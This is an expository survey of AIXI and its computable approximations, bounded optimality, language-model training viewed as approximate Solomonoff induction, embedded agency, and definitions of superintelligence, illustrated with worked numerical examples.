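Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable under its original definition with an infinite horizon, on reference machines they built for the purpose. In that setting, even a nearly optimal agent can fail to be limit computable. Under the new definition, they prove that exact AIXI is incomputable, but that a computer with a halting oracle could compute it in the limit. These bounds don't settle whether it is limit computable without the oracle. The usual summary, that AIXI is not limit computable but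 a nearly optimal version is, omits these distinctions.

### What "approximated from below" can mean

Genewein and colleagues write that algorithms can approximate AIXI "from below" and that more compute is guaranteed to improve them. In computability theory, "from below" means that a program produces rising lower bounds that converge to the right value. Solomonoff's probability M(x) can be approximated this way. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits outputs a string that begins with x. The total never falls, but nobody knows how far below M(x) it still is.

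A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it can fall as more programs finish, even though the totals themselves never do. Suppose the total for the data so far is 0.4 and the total for the same data followed by a 1 is 0.3, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 75%. If newly finished programs raise the first total to 0.6 and leave the second unchanged, the prediction drops to 50%. Leike and Hutter's companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), classifies several versions of Solomonoff's method by how computable they are. The ordinary predictions are limit computable, but no program can approximate them from below or from above.

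The strict meaning cannot apply to AIXI's actions. It would require a program that lists the correct pairs of a history and an action and never withdraws one. Each history has only one correct action, so waiting for that action to appear in the list would be a way to compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score by definition, so a series of improving agents approaches that score from below, and finite tables of AIXI's actions can come arbitrarily close to it. But the score is also incomputable, so a builder could not measure the remaining distance. In 2003, Hutter claimed that the outputs of some algorithm eventually converge to AIXI's exact action. A later theorem guarantees convergence only for a nearly optimal agent.

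### AIXItl

An agent that is computable in the ordinary sense has to leave out part of AIXI. Hutter first considered restricting AIXI's mixture to short, fast environment programs while keeping the exhaustive planning. The resulting agent would outperform any brute-force planner of a given speed, but this is not much of an achievement, because a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

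Hutter's better proposal is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. These programs are candidate agents rather than candidate environments. Each outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

An exaggerated estimate would let a bad program win, so AIXItl first looks for programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward under the universal mixture. It writes out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits, and checks whether the string is a valid proof of this for some program. Only programs with such a proof take part. On each turn AIXItl runs all of them and sets the estimate to zero for any that has not finished after t steps. Hutter proves that AIXItl's guaranteed estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short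 enough proof.

The theorem doesn't cover a program that acts well but can't justify its actions with a high estimate in the time allowed, or one whose estimates are valid but have no short proof of validity. AIXItl may also switch programs in the middle of a plan, and Hutter points out that taking over someone else's chess game is usually very difficult.

AIXItl needs on the order of 2^l × t operations per turn, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of operations allowed per program. Even if each program needed only one operation, 10^26 operations, comparable to a very large AI training run, would be enough for a single action using programs of up to about 86 bits, or 11 bytes. Each added bit doubles the computation. If each program needed a billion operations, the limit would fall to about 56 bits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows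 tenfold each year, which would add 3.3 bits a year. The actual gain would be smaller, because part of that growth comes from better algorithms and AIXItl's algorithm is fixed.

AIXItl starts with a proof search that takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) operations. A proof about a program has to describe the program, so the proof length l_P is typically much larger than the program length l. For proofs of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the search would take about 10^307 operations. AIXItl's own length grows only with the logarithm of its limits, so it is short enough to write, but it could feasibly run only in toy environments.

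Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limit on program length. Katayama describes environments in a programming language in which every program halts, so no timeout is needed, and computes the infinite sum over environments digit by digit. Each digit is final once it appears, whereas a limit computation can revise any of its guesses. Katayama also adds random digits to the environments' weights so that exact ties have probability zero. The agent is computable, but it leaves out computable environments that the language cannot express, and it is no more practical than AIXItl.

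### Physical limits

Computable tasks can still exceed what matter and energy allow. Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that would bind any superintelligence. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules, so erasing 10^26 bits would take at least 290,000 joules, roughly what a laptop battery holds. Real chips use far more energy than this, so they could become much more efficient before reaching the limit. A computation that erased nothing could in theory avoid this minimum.

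Under Bremermann's limit, a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a machine can exchange results. A signal travels at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and it needs at least 21 milliseconds to get from the surface of an Earth-sized computer to its centre. AIXItl could tolerate such delays because its programs run separately, but it would have to collect all their estimates before choosing an action.

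The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. The table compares this limit with smaller budgets, still assuming one operation per program and leaving out the proof search. Each bit erased or processed counts as one operation.

| Budget for one action | Operations | Longest programs covered |
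|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | 10^26 | 86 bits (11 bytes) |
| The Sun's whole output for a year, at Landauer's limit and room temperature | 4 × 10^54 | 181 bits (23 bytes) |
| A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for a year at Bremermann's limit | 3 × 10^82 | 274 bits (34 bytes) |
| The whole history of the universe | 10^120 | 399 bits (50 bytes) |

Fifty bytes hold about 50 letters of plain English text.

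### Theorems and assumptions

The figures in the table apply to a method that tries every program, and a cleverer method might do better. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed leaving the search for a better method to the machine itself. His program has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and the goal, which accounts for the resources that computation uses. It looks for a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would be more useful than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone would let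 the search continue, so the proof must also show that making the change now is more useful than waiting for a better one.

Unlike AIXI, a Gödel machine could start running today, with any existing learning program as its first problem solver, but it might never improve. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited resources the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. With limited resources, it also misses those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either.

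Whether anything can avoid exhaustive search is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. Many of its best-known limits are assumptions. One is that P is not equal to NP, or roughly, that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. AIXItl looks for solutions of this kind, because a computer can check a proof or run a program fairly quickly. If P did equal NP, AIXItl's searches could run without the exponential factors, in a time that grew only as a power of l, t and l_P. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it.

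A new algorithm can refute an assumption of this kind. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP because it holds, roughly, that the number of steps needed to solve some NP problems must grow exponentially with the size of the input. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations produced by AI systems. A refutation would allow faster searches but would not show that P equals NP, because the number of steps could grow more slowly than an exponential and still faster than any power of the input size.

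Even a true hardness result may matter less than it seems to. Such results often concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less compute. By contrast, the proof that AIXI is incomputable does not depend on how many steps a computation takes, so no faster algorithm or computer could overturn it.

AIXI's definition ignores running time, as Hutter's example of encryption illustrates. RSA encryption relies on the assumption that finding the two prime factors of a very large number takes too long. But "find the factors, then decrypt" is a short program, and AIXI needs little data to learn a short program, however long that program takes to run. Decryption is therefore easy for AIXI.

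### An approximation that ran: MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXItl keeps a general guarantee but needs more computation than anyone could supply. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up most of the generality to get an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two computationally demanding parts of AIXI, the mixture of all programs and the search through all futures.

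It uses prediction suffix trees in place of all programs. Such a tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, by counting what followed the same bits earlier. If three 1s and no 0s have followed a context, the counting rule gives another 1 a probability of 3.5/4, or 87.5%. A tree may look back at most D bits, and trees differ in how far they look back in each context. Even for D = 5, there are 458,330 possible trees.

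The agent uses a method called context tree weighting to mix all of these trees without visiting each one. At every node, the method gives equal weight to the possibility that earlier bits add nothing to the prediction and the possibility that the next earlier bit matters. Repeating this average from the bottom of the tree to the top gives exactly the weighted mixture of all trees up to depth D. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that the weights fall exponentially with the size of the tree, so the agent keeps a limited form of Solomonoff's preference for simplicity.

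The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its model and averaging their rewards. It mostly samples actions that have done well so far, but occasionally tries neglected ones. Noughts and crosses has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations a turn, so an exhaustive search nine turns deep would cover about 10^47 sequences. The agent needed 2,500 samples a turn to play nearly optimally.

The 2011 journal version tests the agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, on nine small problems without giving it the rules of any of them. In one, called Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, finding the gold earns 10, and listening loses 1 but indicates the right door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door loses 6.5 points on average after listening once, but gains about 6.7 after listening twice with the same result, so a good agent has to learn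 to give up points for information before it acts.

| Problem | Turns of experience | Samples per turn | Search time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

These are the resources the agent needed for nearly optimal play. It matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, and nobody knows the best policy for it.

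The experiments showed that AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm, which had been an open question. They also showed how much of AIXI's ability the agent had lost. Half a million turns is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random. The trees for that game used only the last 64 bits of history, and a turn takes 25 bits, so the agent's model covered fewer than three turns. This was enough because every observation showed the whole board. The agent would have failed in an environment that depended on something further back, and the theory guarantees good prediction only if some tree in the class describes the environment well. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI has arguably not developed mainly from this theory.

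### Self-AIXI and its successors

Later theorists have looked for universal agents that do not plan exhaustively. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all sequences of actions. It has a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and it uses the mixture of policies as a model of itself. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as the self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Its choices become new data for the self-model, so its predictions improve along with its behaviour.

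This works only if the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the original paper assumed this without constructing such a class. The usual construction relies on a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Such oracles can be limit computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to worlds containing several such agents, which AIXI's own class of environments excludes.

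*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops the model of the environment as well. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from a small share of random actions. If AIQI counts reward over ten turns, it learns the total for turn 1 only after turn 10, so it uses at least ten predictors in rotation, each learning from its own turns.

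Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible performance, provided that its predictors include the truth about its own future rewards. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic agent meets this standard in every environment when ε is below a quarter. As with BayesExp, the guarantee still holds if a random action leads AIQI into a trap. Kim and Lee's techniques also give a proof for Self-AIXI that doesn't need the special assumptions of the original proof.

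Self-AIXI and AIQI replace exhaustive planning with prediction, but they still predict with a universal class of hypotheses. If a reflective oracle supplies that class, a computer could at best approximate either agent by making successive guesses that converge at an unknown time.

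## Intelligence with finite resources

The agents derived from AIXI all start with the ideal and leave something out. This suggests that real AI systems are weaker versions of AIXI that approach it as they gain compute. In an older tradition, limited resources are part of the definition of intelligence, and a system that copes well with scarcity differs in kind from one that has never faced it. Engineers would start in different places depending on which view they hold.

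### Limits in the definition

Economists long modelled people and firms as perfectly rational, meaning that they always choose the action with the highest expected utility given what they know. The model lets economists prove theorems about markets, but it assumes that thinking takes no time. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed studying bounded rationality instead, in which effective computation is "one of the most important weapons of survival". He worked mainly on satisficing, which means searching only until something good enough turns up. Someone who sells a house this way sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

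Satisficing describes the way many people make decisions, but it doesn't specify which decision rule a designer should build. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) looked for a standard that does. They rejected perfect rationality because no real agent can achieve it outside trivial environments. They also rejected a weaker standard, common in AI, that only requires an agent to eventually find the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. I. J. Good had suggested taking the time spent deliberating into account, so that the agent picks the best combination of thinking and acting. But working out which calculations are worth doing also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

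Russell and Subramanian therefore moved the choice from actions to programs, since programs are what designers control. The best program for a machine M is

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

Here L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so V already accounts for any utility lost by being slow. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest V of any in L_M.

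A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a tiny fraction play legal chess, but under tournament rules at least one has the best expected score, so some program always meets the standard. The formula also partly addresses Bennett's complaint about judging software by itself, because the score depends on the program, the machine and the world together.

Cognitive scientists use much the same idea, called computational rationality, to explain human behaviour. They work out which strategy would be best for a mind with a certain memory, speed and precision, then check whether people follow it. Some apparent irrationality, such as considering only a few options, may be a sensible use of limited time. The explanation is convincing only if researchers measure the limits independently, because otherwise they could pick limits that make almost any behaviour look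 optimal.

### A one-second deadline

Suppose a robot has one second to choose an action. An exact planner needs ten seconds to find the best action, which would score 1.0. If the robot stops the planner after one second, the best action found so far scores only 0.4 on average. A rule of thumb takes half a second and scores 0.9.

| Program | Time used | Reward if thinking is free | Reward with a one-second deadline | Reward if each second costs 0.02 |
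|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 10 s | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Planner cut off early | 1 s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.5 s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The best program that meets the deadline is the rule of thumb, not a shortened version of the ideal. An engineer who trimmed the planner until it met the deadline would end up with 0.4.

Russell and Subramanian prove the general rule for a simple class of problems, in which each decision is separate and the designer has a fixed set of procedures with known running times and qualities. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second used, it runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. In the example, the exact planner does better than the rule of thumb only if the penalty is less than about 0.0105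 per second.

When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running any one of them. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 20 seconds, and the robot can act the instant it arrives. The rule of thumb alone scores 0.9 × 0.975, or about 0.88. Running the rule first and then the planner scores 0.9 if the deadline falls between 0.5 and 10.5 seconds, and 1.0 if it falls later, for an average of 0.925.

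The numbers in the example are invented, and the planner would win with some other numbers. On a machine ten times as fast, for instance, it would finish just in time, so extra compute can move the best program towards the ideal. Many good programs combine the two approaches. A chess engine searches a few moves ahead and then uses a quick estimate to judge the resulting positions. Russell and Subramanian suspected that programs designed to find the right answer eventually are often poor starting points for programs that must find a good answer soon, but they called this unproven.

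Their own standard is hard to use. A designer must specify a machine, a utility function and a probability for every environment, so the standard depends on the designer's assumptions much as the Legg-Hutter measure depends on the reference machine. The set of programs is finite but far too large to search. Their worked example is an automatic mail sorter, which has to read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives. For harder problems, they define a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex cases, running it on a machine faster by a constant factor would let it match the best program on the original machine.

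### Wang's definition

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a working definition that *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) dates to 1995. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" means the system has too little memory and time for everything it might do, has to work in real time, and faces tasks whose content nobody specified before it was built. To adapt, it has to predict the future from past experience and divide limited resources among unlimited demands. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Wang also cares more about effort than outcome, so a system that makes the fullest use of what it has can be intelligent even if it fails.

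AIXI meets half of this definition. It starts without knowing its environment, and Hutter points out that all its inferences are tentative. AIXI even has to learn deductive logic, and does so only if logic helps it earn reward. But it has all the resources it could need. Hutter's theory assumes unlimited computation, AIXI remembers its whole history perfectly, and the environment does not change while AIXI calculates each action, however long that takes. AIXI is therefore not intelligent under Wang's definition, although it is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's.

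Wang has a strong point. Minds devote much of their effort to deciding what to attend to, what to forget and when to stop thinking, and AIXI never has to do any of this. But it seems odd to deny that a system is intelligent because it has too much memory, since a person doesn't become less intelligent by buying a bigger notebook. Wang can answer that demands on any real system can always outgrow its resources. That is right, but it means the definition excludes only systems nobody can build. A more practical weakness is that the definition gives no way to say how much more intelligent one finite system is than another. The AI researcher François Chollet later tried to solve this problem by measuring how efficiently systems learn.

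The two sides could share a standard. A designer could fill the set E in Russell and Subramanian's formula with all computable environments, weighted as in the Legg-Hutter measure, and count the time each program spends thinking. Some program would then have the highest score on each finite machine. Nobody could compute that score, let alone search for the program, but the thought experiment suggests that AIXI may be a reasonable standard for judging finite systems even if it is a bad design to copy.

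### Language-model training as approximate universal prediction

The best case for the "weaker copy" view comes from the way engineers train language models. The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving each candidate a probability. If the token that comes next had probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one eighth gives 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The total loss over a text is almost exactly the length of the file that a compression program would produce using the model's predictions, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it.

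Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that this training leads towards Solomonoff induction. Their argument begins with a theorem about predictors that learn from many sources at once. Suppose that half the training sequences come from a coin with two heads and half from a fair coin. Of every 16 sequences, the 8 from the two-headed coin all start with three heads, and on average so does 1 of the 8 from the fair coin. The fourth toss is always heads for the two-headed coin and heads half the time for the fair coin, so on average it is heads in 8.5 of these 9 sequences, or about 94%. To minimise its average loss, a network must therefore give heads that probability after three heads, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. The network's weights stay fixed as it predicts, and its predictions depend on the tosses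 it has seen in the current sequence.

The theorem holds for any mixture of sources, including the mixture of all programs weighted by length, for which the ideal predictor is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) use this to train a network on the output of a universal machine fed with random bits, with limits on program length, running time and output length. As the limits rise, the training data converge to Solomonoff's distribution. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, any computable way of choosing programs that gives every program some chance has the same effect as fair coin tosses on a different universal machine. Choosing the training data therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine.

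Companies train on text and code that people wrote, so the argument also assumes that these come from enough different processes to stand in for random programs. Genewein and colleagues describe such data as "highly biased but approximately universal". This assumption is probably the weakest in the argument, and they concede that even vast datasets don't cover the outputs of all computable programs. The bias does have a practical advantage because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues note, human data match the tasks people want done, whereas random programs mostly don't.

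The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, so the argument depends on how close real networks come to meeting them.

### How close the networks come

For some simple sources, researchers know the exact Bayesian predictor and can compare a network with it. One such predictor is context tree weighting, which the agent MC-AIXI-CTW uses. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on 256-bit sequences from the kind of source this method handles. The largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, predicted as well as the exact method. The largest LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, did too. On 1,024-bit sequences, the transformers failed badly and the LSTMs got somewhat worse, whereas context tree weighting works at any length.

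The same team trained networks on the outputs of random programs in a language with seven instructions, running each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Larger networks predicted better. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor for comparison, so the researchers used the programs that had produced the data to calculate an upper limit on its prediction error. All the networks had less error than this limit, but the limit is loose, so it is unclear how close they came to the ideal. The transformers also improved slightly on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

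The evidence for large language models is indirect. Genewein and colleagues report compression tests by Delétang and colleagues on Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained only on text. It compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG format, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC format. A text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters made the images more than twice as large. Something Chinchilla learned from text evidently carried over to other kinds of data.

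Kolmogorov complexity, however, counts the length of the program, and Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. The test used one gigabyte of each kind of data, so the model was 140 times the size of each dataset. At the measured rates, it saves 0.137 gigabytes over PNG for every gigabyte of images, so it would have to compress about 1,000 gigabytes of images to offset its size. That is a modest amount for a model that many people use, but the test used far less, so it provides little evidence about finding short programs.

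Some evidence points the other way. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian's present prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. Falck and colleagues found that large language models systematically violate this condition. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theorem covers only a perfectly trained network, so the violations reveal a gap between real models and the ideal, which they say is still large and will never close completely. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any deviation can count as part of the gap.

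Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small shortfall from the ideal mixture can increase a trained predictor's error. If the predictor's expected log loss over the whole sequence is only η bits higher than the mixture's, its total squared error, averaged over environments by weight, is at most 0.69η higher. In a single environment of weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w.

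Their proof places the predictor's errors after openings so improbable that the errors add little to its expected loss. Suppose the ideal mixture gives an opening a probability of one in a million, and the predictor guesses the next 10,000 bits at random whenever it sees that opening. This adds at most a hundredth of a bit to its expected loss. But in an environment that always begins this way, the predictor guesses all 10,000 bits at random, with a squared error of one half each on Li and Teng's scale, for a total of 5,000. The ideal predictor's total error has a limit proportional to the length of the environment's shortest program, whereas the extra error that the gap allows doubles with every additional bit of that length.

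A model can therefore score very well on average and fail badly on a rare, complicated problem. Li and Teng constructed their worst cases, and no one has shown that ordinary training produces them. They also suggest that engineers could give an important family of tasks a fixed share of the training data. The guarantee for that family would then depend on the share and no longer on how rare the tasks originally were.

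### From prediction to action

AIXI combines a universal predictor with planning and decision-making. *From AGI to ASI* suggests adding planning and decision-making to the trained predictor. The planning could come from search while the model is running, or from the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions. The paper leaves open how far current harnesses, or training with rewards, already do this. It describes its arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive".

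Chess gives some idea of how much planning adds. Genewein and colleagues report Elo ratings, a measure of chess strength, for DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Its network reached at most 1,992 without search and 2,470 with 400 simulated continuations per move. But training can also replace some of the search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the values that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, had calculated for 530 million positions. The transformer reached 2,299 without any explicit search. Stockfish still did better, reaching 2,711 with 50 milliseconds per move.

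This transformer resembles the rule of thumb more than the planner cut off early. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network instead of shortening Stockfish's search. Training searched the programs the network could represent for one that gives good answers in a single pass, which is close to what Russell and Subramanian's formula specifies, though training isn't guaranteed to find the best program. On this evidence, a real system's outputs can be a weaker copy of the ideal's even if the system works quite differently inside.

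Prediction can also mislead an agent about its own actions. Suppose a model learns from records of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The model correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. When it has to act, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is inside, though it is wrong half the time. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. To avoid them, an agent must treat its actions as interventions and learn only from their results. This requires training in which it can act and see what happens.

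They also describe a gap between knowing and doing. In a test called LMAct, leading language models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but played it badly, and more expert demonstrations often didn't help. Genewein and colleagues thought in early 2026 that performance on such interactive tasks was still brittle. Models have nevertheless completed long practical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* cites the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, but still lists robust planning, very long contexts and continual learning as weaknesses of current models.

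### An agent outside its own world

Bounded optimality accounts for the machine an agent runs on, but AIXI is defined without one. AIXI acts on the world from outside, and none of the environments it considers can contain it. It also assumes when planning that it will always choose actions by the same formula, so none of its hypotheses include an accident damaging its memory or an engineer changing its goals. Researchers use the term "embedded agency" for the problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

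A second AIXI causes a similar problem. If two of them play a game, each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment has no weight in either one's mixture. Their predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true environment has positive weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. Suppose Ann's best strategy is not among those Bob considers. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best strategy may change to one missing from Ann's list. If she adds that one, her best strategy may change again. The class of hypotheses has to be rich enough from the start to contain the agents that reason with it.

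Reflective oracles had already solved this for agents outside their environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, put the agent inside its environment. They replace environments with universes, which generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent must then predict its own actions as well as its percepts, and it learns about both from the same history. To make this consistent, they construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and prove that it exists.

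Self-prediction can change what an agent does. Suppose that two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, but if only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. An agent that treats its copy as part of an independent environment refuses, because refusing scores higher whatever the copy does. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Cooperation can be better even if the two agents don't always match. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating scores 3s on average and refusing scores 5 − 4s, so cooperation is better whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71%. A preference for short programs makes such expectations more likely, since a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

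This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's, so refusing earns more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view as rational for embedded agents, but their mathematics doesn't settle the dispute.

The repair also requires the true universe to be in the agent's class with a positive weight, which the new predictor ensures only for the kinds of universe it covers. In general, agents are guaranteed only to approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions nobody has tried. Stronger results need further conditions. The agent also starts with a Solomonoff prior over all computable universes, so it is no easier to run than AIXI.

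Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in agents built on language models, which predict both their own actions and what follows. Developers usually treat this predictor only as a starting point, then train the agent to repeat what earned rewards in the past. That works less well when other agents are also learning, because the past is then a poor guide to how they will behave. A finite agent can in principle belong to a computable world, but it cannot fully simulate a rival as complex as itself, so it must decide how much of its limited time to spend on a simpler model of that rival.

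## Superintelligence that could be built

A practical superintelligence (ASI) has to run on real chips, unlike AIXI, and do far more than match a person, which would be enough for an AGI. This definition doesn't specify whom an ASI must outperform, at how many things, or by how much.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

In 1998 Bostrom required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it more loosely as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the 2014 definition along with Bostrom's descriptions of three forms of superintelligence.

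A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints Bostrom's illustrations. A mind running a million times as fast as ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At 10,000 times our speed, it could watch a dropped teacup fall for hours, and meanwhile order a new cup and read a couple of scientific papers. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. If a whole simulated society ran faster and faster, its members might notice only that the physical world was slowing down.

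A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance in many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter of the book, such a system is best at tasks that its members can divide up and do in parallel. Suppose a proof takes one mathematician ten years because each step depends on the one before. Adding nine more mathematicians might not shorten the work, but a mind ten times as fast would finish in a year.

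A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. In principle, a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, and so solve any computable problem, but they would be following a better program than their own. Quality is therefore distinct from speed. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, speed comes from the machine and quality from the program it runs. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* concludes that an AI whose hardware held it to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

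*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could take all three forms of superintelligence. This follows almost by definition from the paper's strict sense of "general", in which people have only some of the abilities of an AGI. If AGI means roughly human-level ability, the conclusion does not follow, because a human-level program on one slow computer would be an AGI but would not be superintelligent until someone improved it or gave it more hardware. The argument does show that the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short.

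Other critics object to the word "intelligence". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) says Bostrom never defines it in a way that anyone could quantify, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different conceptions of it in his book. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence at least refers to performance, which people can measure one domain at a time, but it gives no numbers for "greatly" or "virtually all".

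### The bar in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues describe an AGI that reaches the level of the median person at most cognitive tasks, but they don't expect it to resemble an average person, because current models already exceed people in many respects and are not yet general enough. A system that catches up in its weak areas will therefore be superhuman in many others.

An ASI, as they use the term, reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It does so at virtually everything people do, and it works faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If the group has 30,000 members, about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, the system must improve on 300,000 person-years of expert work in about a year or less. The group can recruit anyone alive, and if one brilliant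 person would do better than the whole group, the system must outperform that person.

They compare the system with a group partly because an ASI may itself be a group. Many copies of today's language models work in parallel, and one ASI might consist of millions of instances. Because the standard is so high, they don't have to decide when many systems count as one.

Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people become more capable as their technology and education improve, so the standard of "better than people" would otherwise keep rising. Without a date, no system could meet the definition, because people could match an ASI at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. They judge that people with 2010 technology could not build an ASI in ten years.

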